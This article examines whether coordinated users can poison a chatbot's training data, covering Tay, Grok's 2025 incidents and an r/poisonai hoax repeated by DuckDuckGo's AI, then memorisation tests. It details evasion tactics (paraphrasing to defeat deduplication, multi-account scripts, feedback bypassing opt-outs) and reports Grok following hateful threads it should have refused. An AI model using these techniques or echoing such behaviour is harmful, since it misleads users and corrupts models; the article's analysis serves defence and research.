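# Data poisoning through coordinated user interaction: does a chatbot generalise from a few examples?

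## What is the hypothesis, and how can users change a chatbot?

Data poisoning means placing examples in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. In the classic version, the attacker can edit the training data directly. Chatbot companies keep users' conversations and ratings and train later models on some of that material, so anyone with an account can also try to get a few examples into the next model's training data. In coordinated interaction, many people, or one person with many accounts, send a chatbot similar messages or ratings for a shared purpose.

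In a hypothetical case, fifty accounts each hold four conversations with the same chatbot. In every conversation, the user argues in varying words that the country should close its public broadcaster because nobody can trust an institution that depends on state money. Often the user keeps going until the chatbot agrees, then clicks the thumbs-up. Some months later, the company trains a new version on data that includes all two hundred conversations.

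The smallest effect would be memorisation, where the new version repeats the line about the broadcaster, or a close variant, only when a question resembles one from the two hundred conversations. With a topic habit, the chatbot is also hostile when someone asks about the broadcaster's pension fund or its children's programmes, which none of the fifty accounts brought up, but its answers about hospitals and taxes stay the same. With a general rule, the slant also appears on topics and in settings that the conversations never covered. For example, the chatbot might disparage state schools, steer people away from the public health insurer, or make the librarian a liar when a user asks for a short story set in a town library.

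The hypothesis is that a few such exchanges are enough to produce the general rule. Testing it requires carefully chosen held-out prompts, meaning questions that were not in the training examples.

People often merge the claim that a researcher who picks training examples by hand can shift a model's behaviour broadly with the claim that ordinary users, acting together, can do the same to a chatbot already in public use. Even if the first is true, the second could be false, because a company makes a series of choices between receiving a message and training on it.

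### How training sets a model's behaviour

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and code that uses them to predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates pre-training, the longest stage of training, with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first the model's predictions are close to random. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the weights slightly so that a likely word, such as "right" or "around", gets a higher probability. After training on a vast amount of text, the model can continue almost any passage.

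A model that continues passages is not yet a useful assistant, so the company trains it further. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples, each with a conversation so far, $c$, and a reply, $r$. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, write the quantity that this training increases as

$$\sum_{t} \log M_\theta(r_t \mid c,\, r_{<t})$$

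Here $M_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $r_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reply (a token is a word or a piece of one). The sum grows as the model gives each token of the reply a higher probability, given everything before it. The trainer supplies a reply, and training adjusts the weights to make that reply more likely.

Training on preference feedback needs no written model answer, only judgments of replies that the model has already produced. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, set out two common methods. Both start from the same measure of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$:

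$$\log P_{\text{now}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{fixed}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $P_{\text{now}}$ is the probability the model in training gives the reply, and $P_{\text{fixed}}$ is the probability under a reference model that does not change. The difference measures how much more likely the reply has become. Direct Preference Optimization takes pairs of replies and widens the gap between the preferred and rejected ones. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization uses single thumbs-up or thumbs-down marks. It raises the probability of approved replies and lowers that of the others. In both methods, the rater judges replies that the chatbot wrote, so a user can reward the line about the broadcaster only after getting the chatbot to produce it.

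OpenAI says that its models do not keep copies of their training text, and compares a model to a teacher who explains ideas without reciting the books. This suggests that models learn general ideas rather than memorise text. But OpenAI also lists the removal of duplicate content among its safeguards, "to reduce the risk of repeating training data", so it evidently considers verbatim repetition a real risk. Fifty accounts sending the same message would produce this kind of duplicate content.

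All this happens before a version reaches the public. A chatbot's weights stay fixed while it talks to users. A user who persuades it by the tenth message has changed only the text it is working from, which researchers call in-context learning, and the next user gets the same model as before. However, the social network X, which carries the chatbot Grok, warns that opting out of training does not stop "a deployed model from learning as a result of its normal use". The warning comes in a passage about features such as recommendations, and X does not explain whether any weights change.

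### The routes from a user's words to later replies

A user's words can reach later replies by five routes, and only two of them alter the model.

| Route | Whose replies change | How long the effect lasts | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | That user's | Until the conversation ends, or the text drops out of what the model can read | No |
| Stored memory | That account's | Until the user deletes the memory or turns it off | No |
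| Web pages the chatbot retrieves | Those of anyone whose question brings up the page | As long as the page is online and the search finds it | No |
| Ratings used in training | Those of everyone who uses the new version | Until later training reverses it | Yes |
| Conversation logs used in training | Those of everyone who uses the new version | Until later training reverses it | Yes |

Memory is the route most easily mistaken for learning. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that Gemini can use a person's past chats to personalise later ones, and that saved instructions stay until the person deletes them. If the fifty accounts had used a chatbot with such a feature, the people using them might have seen the slant in new chats and concluded that the model had learned it, even though nobody else would see a change.

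Users can also change a chatbot's replies to other people through retrieval, which requires no training. Grok can search public posts on X and the wider web before it answers. A group that floods X with posts about the broadcaster could therefore slant Grok's replies to other people the same day, and those replies would go back to normal once the search stopped returning the posts. X may also pass public posts to xAI, Grok's developer, for training. The same campaign can thus affect replies through retrieval or training, and a slanted reply alone is not enough to tell which was responsible.

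The hypothesis is mostly about poisoning through conversation logs. Weeks and colleagues study dialogue-based learning, in which a company periodically retrains a chatbot on its recent conversations with users. They count Tay, the Twitter chatbot that Microsoft quickly withdrew, as a real case. In the version they describe, the company trains the chatbot to imitate the human side of the conversation, to avoid reinforcing the chatbot's own mistakes. This is close to ideal for a poisoner, who can write the text that the chatbot learns to imitate.

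Other arrangements are much less favourable to users trying to change the chatbot. If a company trains on the chatbot's side instead, every conversation in which the chatbot argued back trains it to argue back. At Google, human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge the replies and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve later models. There the user supplies the question but a reviewer may supply the answer, so the slant would have to get past that reviewer.

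Withdrawing a conversation does not undo training that has already happened. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting*, turning off training for Claude, the company's chatbot, keeps a user's stored chats out of future training runs, but the data stays in models already trained and in runs already under way.

### What the providers say they train on

All five large providers considered here train on consumer conversations in some form. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025)

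A Stanford study of developers' privacy policies found that every company it examined used chats for training by default, and that some offered no way to opt out.

Companies give users different controls over whether their chats are used for training. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). Google trains on Gemini chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on. xAI (2025) offers a switch labelled "Improve the model", but in some regions outside the EU and the UK, people who use Grok without logging in have no such choice. All three companies also offer a temporary or private mode and do not train on chats in it, though some make an exception when the user sends feedback.

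In August 2025, Anthropic started asking its consumer users whether it could train on their chats, which its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents as the user's choice. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* describes the same change as training by default unless the user opts out. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, continually adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only users in Europe and Brazil could opt out at the time, though anyone could delete a chat to keep it out of future training.

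Several of these switches do not fully apply to chats that users rate. If someone who has opted out gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. xAI and X make a similar exception for feedback. Google collects up to the last 24 hours of chats along with a rating, even with Keep Activity off. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It is less clear what the rating itself does. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists "human-preference data" among the material for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google does not say whether it comes from users or from paid raters.

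Letting users opt out of training protects their privacy but does little against poisoning. The people behind the fifty accounts want the company to train on their conversations, so they don't opt out. Each ordinary user who does opt out slightly increases the poisoners' share of the conversations available for training.

Filtering is the more relevant defence, and the companies describe it in general terms. OpenAI and Anthropic reduce or obscure personal data. Google and Meta remove duplicates and screen for quality, and Google also screens for safety. None of them describes a check for a coordinated political slant. They may well run such checks without disclosing them, since a published filter is easier to evade.

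New disclosure laws have not filled the gap. The EU requires providers to publish a summary of training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must disclose whether they trained on user interactions, which kinds of data these included and which services they came from. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answers "No" for interactions with the model itself, which went on the EU market a day after the summary's date, and "Yes" for interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. It does not say how much of this data it used. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness in its *GPAI Training Transparency*. Under California's disclosure law, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets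 in its first filing, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026).

The missing amounts matter a great deal for the invented case. Suppose each of the two hundred conversations is 1,000 tokens long. OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, so the group would contribute less than one part in fifty million. If the company instead put all two hundred into a fine-tuning set of 20,000 conversations, they would make up one per cent of the set. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth, because the companies do not publish how many user conversations they select, how they select them or at which stage of training they use them.

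### Why coordination matters

Hillel and colleagues list the reasons why companies have seen training on user feedback as low-risk. The first is dilution, the idea that so many people give feedback that one person's malicious ratings should hardly count. This holds as long as users act independently, because their quirks differ and largely cancel out. But when two hundred conversations carry the same message, their effects add up.

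Hillel and colleagues dispute even the single-user version of the argument, based on simulations with small open models. In their main test on invented facts, however, they poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples. One person could hardly reach that ten per cent share in the feedback pool of a popular chatbot, so a group has an obvious advantage.

Spreading the work over many accounts also disguises it. If a company keeps at most five conversations per account, one account with two hundred conversations would contribute only five, while fifty accounts with four each would contribute all two hundred. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that the company separates chats from user IDs before using them, and Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. These measures protect privacy, but they also mean that a later reader of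 one conversation cannot easily see that three more came from the same account. The conversations look as if they came from fifty people who happen to share an opinion, and a company hopes to learn widely shared opinions from its users.

Removing duplicates would catch a group that pasted the same text two hundred times, but it would be less effective against two hundred paraphrases, which are easy to produce. Weeks and colleagues ran their attack with automated agents built on language models. The agents posed as users and fitted each message to the conversation without human supervision, so one person with a script could run all fifty accounts.

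## Did Tay, Grok or other public chatbots learn a rule from their users?

Users made Microsoft's Tay post hateful text, largely by telling it what to post, but nobody outside the company has shown that the attack changed how Tay answered other people. Tay is nonetheless the usual example of users teaching a chatbot an ideology, and catalogues of attacks on AI systems list it. The causes of Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 and of the false search answer that a Reddit group brought about in 2026 are better documented. In both cases, the most likely cause is text that the model read just before it replied.

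### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman, on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. It sent its first tweet at 1:14 pm, according to TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016), which is 8:14 am on the US East Coast if the Nigerian site used Lagos time. Microsoft's engineers had trained Tay on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) explains that they expected it to pick up more language patterns from its conversations.

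Microsoft was vague about how this learning would work. On launch day, one of Tay's developers told BuzzFeed that it would get smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you" (quoted in Walker, 2016). Fortune (2016), citing Microsoft's blog post, reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. Both descriptions refer to personalisation, which a stored memory can provide without affecting other users.

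Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, reconstructed the rest of the day from tweets and forum posts. The first thread about Tay on /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking strangers, opened at 11:00 am. For almost six hours, the board's users sent Tay abuse more or less at random and shared the funniest replies. Thomas thinks this did not poison Tay. At about 4:50 pm, a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would copy whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions and a demonstration on /pol/. Thomas does not give a time zone, but the trick was public for more than seven hours before Tay went offline if the times are Eastern, or more than four if they are Pacific.

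Tay signed off just past midnight after sending about a hundred tweets a minute, a total of more than 96,000 by the count in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016).

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. The company first attributed Tay's behaviour to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another statement, quoted in DW's *A racist machine*, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday 25 March Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He described a coordinated attack on a specific vulnerability, which Microsoft had missed despite filters and tests with small groups of users. The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) pointed out that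 the company did not explain what the vulnerability was. The word fits the "repeat after me" command well, but it would also fit a system that learned from anyone without checking what they taught it.

### Copying, reuse or an outlook?

The simplest explanation for Tay's offensive tweets is that it copied them on command. A user tweeted "repeat after me", Tay agreed, the user sent something offensive, and Tay posted it. The user could then screenshot only the last tweet, making it look like Tay's own opinion. The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer went through tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and concluded that dictation was "almost always" behind the objectionable ones, but *Repeat After Me* (Ottenheimer, 2016) includes only a small, non-random sample. The Verge searched the same feed and concluded that many of the nastiest tweets were copies, but that some of the stranger ones were unprompted.

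Copying on command does not even require memorisation, because the chatbot can repeat text within a conversation without retaining it afterwards. Thomas (2016), in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun*, guessed that Tay's command was left over from ALICE, an old open-source chatbot with hand-written rules. ALICE does echo whatever follows "repeat this", but it replied with only a row of dots when Thomas typed "repeat after me", so the two match only loosely. Whatever its origin, a command that works for every user from the first minute is not one that users taught.

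A stronger claim is that Tay stored what people dictated and reused it elsewhere. IEEE Spectrum wrote that Tay "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, makes a similar claim. Its entry on Tay, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, says that users skewed Tay's dataset with "repeat after me" and that Tay then used the same language with innocent people. Neither account gives an example of a sentence that one user dictated and Tay later repeated to someone else, which would be good evidence for the claim. Thomas also made this claim at first, but withdrew it the same day after looking for dictated text that Tay had reused and finding none.

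A chatbot can in principle learn toxic language from reused conversations. Weeks and colleagues showed this in a laboratory simulation by retraining a chatbot on conversations. A developer calling himself bitshepard told the forum Hacker News that his home-made chatbot became casually racist a day or two after it went live, and still made an occasional racist remark months later. He could use its logs to trace the remarks to one particularly vitriolic person. Nobody outside Microsoft can do this for Tay.

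The strongest interpretation is that Tay absorbed an outlook from its users. The BBC's *Tay* described the chatbot's views as a result of "nurture, not nature", and Snopes (2016) said the episode proved beyond doubt that Tay could learn something. But Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said it was unclear how much Tay had learned.

Tay's tweets contradicted one another, which is evidence against it having adopted the trolls' general attitude. If it had, its tweets should have leaned the same way most of the time. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", and also wrote "i love feminism now". It described Caitlyn Jenner, the Olympic champion who had come out as a transgender woman the year before, as a hero and a beautiful woman, but another tweet denied that she was a real woman. The Verge checked that nobody had asked Tay to repeat either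 remark about Jenner.

The contradictions are not quite conclusive, because people had written some of Tay's replies, and a chatbot with both a learned slant and scripted replies would contradict itself too. The Guardian reported that Microsoft's privacy statement described a mixture of AI and text written by staff, including improvisational comedians. Tay gave safe stock answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014. It also gave several users almost identical replies condemning Gamergate, an online campaign notorious for harassing women in gaming.

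### The reply about Ricky Gervais

People who believe that Tay learned from the trolls usually cite one exchange. In the middle of a long and fairly banal conversation, a user asked whether the British comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

Nobody had dictated this reply, so copying on command cannot explain it. Ottenheimer dismisses it as an illogical sequence and notes that The Guardian found few such examples among nearly 100,000 tweets. That suggests such replies were rare, but it does not explain where this one came from.

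Tay may have picked up Hitler's name from users before it tweeted that Ricky Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism", since they had been sending it remarks about him. But Tay had also trained on public text before launch, and comparisons to Hitler were not unique to /pol/. Thomas read the sentence as an ordinary product of a system that links words it has often seen together and fits them into a pattern. He suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have answered that he learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. No earlier tweet has surfaced from which Tay could have copied the phrase.

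The reply about Gervais is poor evidence that Tay had adopted an outlook. It insults Gervais and atheists by connecting them with Hitler, which a chatbot that had come to admire Hitler would have little reason to do. In other tweets, Tay repeated that Hitler was right. The reply and those tweets together suggest that Tay had no settled view of him.

The exchange shows that Tay could produce an offensive sentence that no user had dictated. But a badly filtered model might have done the same at 8:15 that morning, before any troll had found it. To show that Tay had learned from its users, someone would have had to ask it the same question before the attack and get a different kind of answer.

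Two other replies are more suggestive. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses an exchange in which Tay was asked whether the Holocaust had happened and answered "It was made up", with an emoji of clapping hands. This is at least a stance, and one that /pol/ would have liked. But Tay's attackers were pushing Nazi themes all day, so the reply would show at most a habit tied to that topic. The same words could also answer almost any question about whether something happened. In the other reply, Tay wrote that it had "heard ppl saying i wouldn't mind trump". The Guardian connected this with a user who had spent time coaching Tay on Donald Trump's immigration plans. If Tay was answering that user, the personalisation that Microsoft had advertised would be enough to explain the reply.

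Microsoft deleted many of Tay's offensive tweets and never published its architecture or full logs. It is unclear whether Tay's weights could change while it was online. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay early on, called it a search engine and not AI. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is right, the Gervais reply may have been just a bad search result.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

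On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and accused people with Jewish surnames of anti-white activism. Users could have influenced it through their X posts, which Grok receives both in training and when composing a reply.

xAI blamed the text that Grok was reading, not its training. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code connected to Grok, and the update brought back a set of old instructions. These belonged to the system prompt, the text that a company places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. The update was live for 16 hours. To find the culprits, xAI ran what engineers call ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see which of them matter. It identified three passages. Grok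 was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", it should reflect the tone and context of a post, and it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok follow earlier posts in the same thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused.

Instructions to match the thread explain some of the posts well. Czopek (2025), in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, traces one series to a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name, which had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". A user then asked Grok which historical figure would deal best with this problem, and Grok named Hitler. The thread was angry and the question was leading, and Grok's answer continued in the same spirit. In other cases, Grok brought up Nazi themes without such prompting, which the instructions explain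 less well.

Before xAI gave its full account, some observers suspected that training had caused Grok's behaviour. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* raised the possibility that X's users, who had moved to the right under Elon Musk's ownership, had gradually poisoned Grok's training data. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who once worked at Twitter, thought this was possible but said nobody could tell without seeing the data. He thought a change in training was a more likely cause than the system prompt, but he had not seen the three passages that xAI later blamed. The public then knew mainly of a different line, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.

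Other experts pointed to both training and instructions. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, told Czopek that chatbots reflect the people who make them. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, said that X posts are full of conspiracy theories and that a single sentence in the instructions can completely change how a chatbot responds. The two causes are compatible, since a model can imitate extremists only if its training data includes their writing, and the instructions influence when it does so.

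The timing favours xAI's account over a slow drift in X's user base, which would not make Grok turn antisemitic overnight, as Engadget also observed. But a newly trained version could, and Musk had announced a much improved Grok on 4 July. Outsiders could not rerun xAI's experiments on the system as it stood that day, so they have only the company's word for its explanation, and the company would rather blame old code than its training.

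In either case, a change of instructions is not learning from users. For Grok, the context $c$ in the formula of Weeks and colleagues has two parts, so the probability of each token in its reply is

$$M_\theta(r_t \mid s,\, h,\, r_{<t})$$

where $s$ is the system prompt and $h$ is the thread Grok is answering. xAI wrote $s$ and X users wrote $h$. Learning from users, in the sense of the hypothesis, would mean that their posts had changed the weights, $\theta$. Then the slant would appear in new threads that contained nothing hateful, and it would remain after xAI deleted the old instructions.

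In May 2025 Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI traced this to an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. A changed instruction can therefore produce a slant across unrelated topics without any training on user messages. Such a slant is not sufficient evidence of a learned rule unless the tester also knows what instructions the model had.

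Musk once asked users to post "divisive facts" for Grok to train on, meaning things that were politically incorrect but true. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that Covid-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. His request was close to an open call for coordinated poisoning, but xAI has not disclosed whether it trained on the replies, so no one can connect them to anything Grok wrote later. OpenAI's GPT-4o episode of 2025 is more informative about how users can influence a model through training, because OpenAI did train on their ratings.

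### The poisoning communities of 2026

Tay's attackers mostly wanted to amuse themselves, but the groups that formed in 2026 want to damage AI models. The best known is the Reddit community r/poisonai, which AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) calls r/poison. It began in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Members write false stories and hope that AI companies will collect them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement that hopes to feed future models so much bad material that people stop finding them useful.

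Many posts on r/poisonai are deliberately absurd. In one story, Donald Trump died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after being bitten by Vice President JD Vance, who had just died at the age of 205. In the same story, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had assured Trump that the bite would give him superpowers, citing an article Kennedy wrote in red crayon as a teenager.

By 25 June, the search engine DuckDuckGo was giving users the false answer that Trump and Vance had died of rabies. The answer came from Search Assist, which, according to DuckDuckGo, scans the web for relevant pages, writes a short answer from them, and links to one or two sources. Here it cited a false article from an outlet called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo*. A fake news site, apparently run largely by AI, had picked up the subreddit's story, according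 to Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026), so the joke appeared to have independent confirmation.

No step in this chain requires training. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) lists the Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI models behind DuckDuckGo's AI tools. OpenAI released the weights of one of them, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, ten months before anyone wrote the rabies story. It is unclear which model produced the answer, but any of them could have done so by summarising the pages the search had found. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and complained that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist.

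Many people have nevertheless called this data poisoning. The OECD's AI-generated incident entry, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), does so in its title. The confusion is older than the rabies story. In February 2026 a BBC technology journalist got ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to tell people that he was exceptionally good at eating hot dogs. The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the stunt in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). A commenter there reported that, in a similar test, retrieved text took precedence over what a model's weights contained. The journalist later told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had also found AI answers about health that drew on a fake study a company had put online.

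Retrieval is an easy target because each answer draws on so little text. Researchers quoted in 404 Media's *AI Search* found that 13 words of retrieved text on a site such as Reddit could get AI agents to produce spam fairly consistently. If Search Assist writes an answer from two pages, one planted page is half of its source material, but the same page would be a tiny fraction of a training set of trillions of tokens. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that poisoning attacks are "pretty effective" and need little material. That describes the DuckDuckGo case well, but it does not follow that the same few posts would affect a model's weights.

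The posts may still reach a training set. Ford expects AI companies to tolerate some poison on Reddit, because they badly need human-written text and their models can learn grammar and vocabulary even from nonsense. Reddit has taken no action against r/poisonai, which it considers "clearly satire". One could test whether the rabies story had got into the weights of a model trained after June 2026 by switching off its search and asking how Trump was doing. If it answered that he had died of rabies, it would have memorised the story. To show that it had learned a general rule, it would also have to do something like invent deaths for politicians the subreddit had never mentioned. A model might also learn a much narrower rule, that posts in r/poisonai are jokes. The news reports on the case describe no such test.

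### What each case can show

| Case | Likeliest source of the replies | Did the slant reach topics that users had not raised? | Public evidence of changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Mostly sentences that users dictated | In a few odd replies, which may have other causes | None |
| Grok, May 2025 | An altered instruction | Yes, including baseball and taxes | None |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions and posts in the same thread, by xAI's account | In some unprompted posts | None, though Messing suspected a change in training |
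| DuckDuckGo, 2026 | Planted web pages | No reported cases | None |

Tay and DuckDuckGo show that a coordinated group can get a public AI system to produce text that its owner would never have approved. With DuckDuckGo, the text also reached people outside the group. Neither case is much evidence about generalisation. Grok's behaviour in May 2025 was as broad as the hypothesis predicts, but that breadth came from xAI's side of the system.

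These cases don't count against the hypothesis either. A company could have trained on coordinated conversations and given its model a slight general slant without anyone noticing, because slight slants don't get reported. To detect one, someone would have to ask the model the same questions before and after the training, from new accounts, with search and memory switched off and the system prompt unchanged. Journalists who started looking after the first offensive tweet could not do this, and it can no longer be done for Tay.

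## What evidence separates a general rule from memorised replies?

A slant on new topics is evidence of a general rule only if a model with the same training, minus the poisoned examples, shows no such slant or a clearly weaker one. In the hypothetical case of the two hundred conversations, even a stream of abuse about the public broadcaster would not show that the model had learned a general rule, because a model that had only memorised the conversations would produce it too.

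### Comparing models trained with and without an example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation for models that label things such as photographs. A model has memorised a label if it gets it right after training on that photograph, but probably wouldn't after training only on the others. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the definition to language models. Their measure is

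$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[\text{acc}(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[\text{acc}(A(S), x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a training example, such as one conversation, and $S$ is a random subset of the available examples. The training procedure $A$ produces the model $A(S)$ from $S$, and $\text{acc}$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that this model predicts correctly. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many subsets and training runs. The first average covers the runs that included $x$, and the second covers those that left it out.

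Suppose models trained on a conversation predict 90 per cent of its tokens, and models trained without it predict 50 per cent. The conversation scores 0.4, the difference between the two, so the models trained on it learned something from it that the other examples did not supply. A sentence like "Paris is a city in France" scores close to zero, because the models predict it well either way.

The measure needs averages because training is partly random. Two runs on identical data give slightly different models, and this difference can hide the effect of removing one document. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was in roughly 100 of the training sets and missing from the other 300, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document. Separate groups of just 96 models produced nearly the same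 ranking of documents.

A model with a high memorisation score may still have learned a general rule. In Feldman's theory, a model sometimes has to memorise a rare example to do well on others of its kind. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) supports this with evidence from image classifiers, which became more accurate on test images that looked like the ones they had memorised. Similarly, a chatbot could recite the line about the broadcaster and also change how it talks about public institutions in general.

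A low score can mislead too. Near-duplicates tend to score low, because removing one copy leaves the others in place. Taken one at a time, the two hundred conversations might all score close to zero even if the model knew the line by heart. The tester should therefore add or remove them as a group, $G$. Zhang and colleagues also define the influence of one example on a model's performance on a different one. Adapted to the group, this becomes

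$$\text{infl}(G \Rightarrow q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{with } G}\big[h(q)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{without } G}\big[h(q)\big]$$

where $q$ is a prompt and $h(q)$ is the share of answers to it that disparage a public institution. Memorisation predicts a large influence when $q$ comes from the two hundred conversations and almost none elsewhere. A general rule predicts that the influence will still be well above zero when $q$ is about state schools.

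### Cheaper measures, and what they miss

Nobody is going to retrain a large commercial model hundreds of times to settle this, so researchers have looked for measures that need fewer runs. It is tempting simply to check whether the model reproduces a training text. But a model can also produce a text it has never seen, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?*, for instance when it adds two numbers correctly. They compare the trained model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more data, and measure memorisation in bits:

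$$\text{mem}(x) \approx \log_2 \max\{p_{\text{trained}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\} - \log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

If the reference model gives a reply a probability of $2^{-60}$ and the trained model gives it $2^{-20}$, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. If both give it $2^{-20}$, the trained model has memorised none of it, because any good model would give the reply the same probability.

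Morris and colleagues use "generalisation" for the rest of a model's knowledge about a text, meaning its knowledge of the patterns that produce such text. This is different from a general rule in the sense of the hypothesis. A reference model that never saw the two hundred conversations would not share their slant. If the trained model had become hostile to public institutions in general, it would predict the conversations better than the reference model, and that would count as memorisation. The measure can therefore detect that the model learned something from the conversations, but not how broadly it applies what it learned.

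Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, describe a test that requires only the trained model. They compare the probability of a passage after its original lead-in with its average probability after random lead-ins. "John Doe" is a likely continuation of "The murder was committed by", but it is also a common name for an unidentified person, so producing it is little evidence of memorisation. With the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55 and 90 per cent of the passages that an ordinary test would classify as memorised were merely common. The same comparison would show whether the line about the broadcaster is tied to particular prompts. However, if the model produces the line after almost any prompt, it may have learned a catchphrase rather than a general outlook.

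A company can estimate in advance which texts a model will memorise. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) counted a text as memorised if a fine-tuned model produced its second 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. One small model memorised 4.1 per cent of texts from a collection of chatbot conversations, compared with 0.015 per cent of ordinary web text, apparently because conversations contain a lot of repeated and templated text. Using features such as how poorly the model predicts a text before fine-tuning, their classifier ranked a memorised conversation above a non-memorised one about 90 per cent of the time.

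Removing the texts with the highest predicted risk greatly reduced memorisation. This might do little to prevent slanted answers, because a conversation can shift a model's answers even if the model never reproduces it.

### Tests at increasing distance from the training examples

The most direct evidence comes from asking the model questions that are less and less like the two hundred conversations. At each step, the tester compares its answers with those of a model trained without those conversations.

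| Test | Example | What a slant here supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | A question copied from one of the conversations | At least memorisation |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words | At least memorisation, of a kind that survives rewording |
| New question on the topic | Is the broadcaster's pension fund well run? | At least a topic habit |
| Unrelated topic | Are state schools doing a good job? | A general rule |
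| Unrelated topic in a new format | Write a short story set in a town library | A general rule that also affects what the model does for users |

Paraphrases are the hardest of these to interpret. If a reworded question keeps the broadcaster's name and the phrase "state money", the model may still be retrieving a stored reply. A good set of paraphrases changes the distinctive words as well as the word order.

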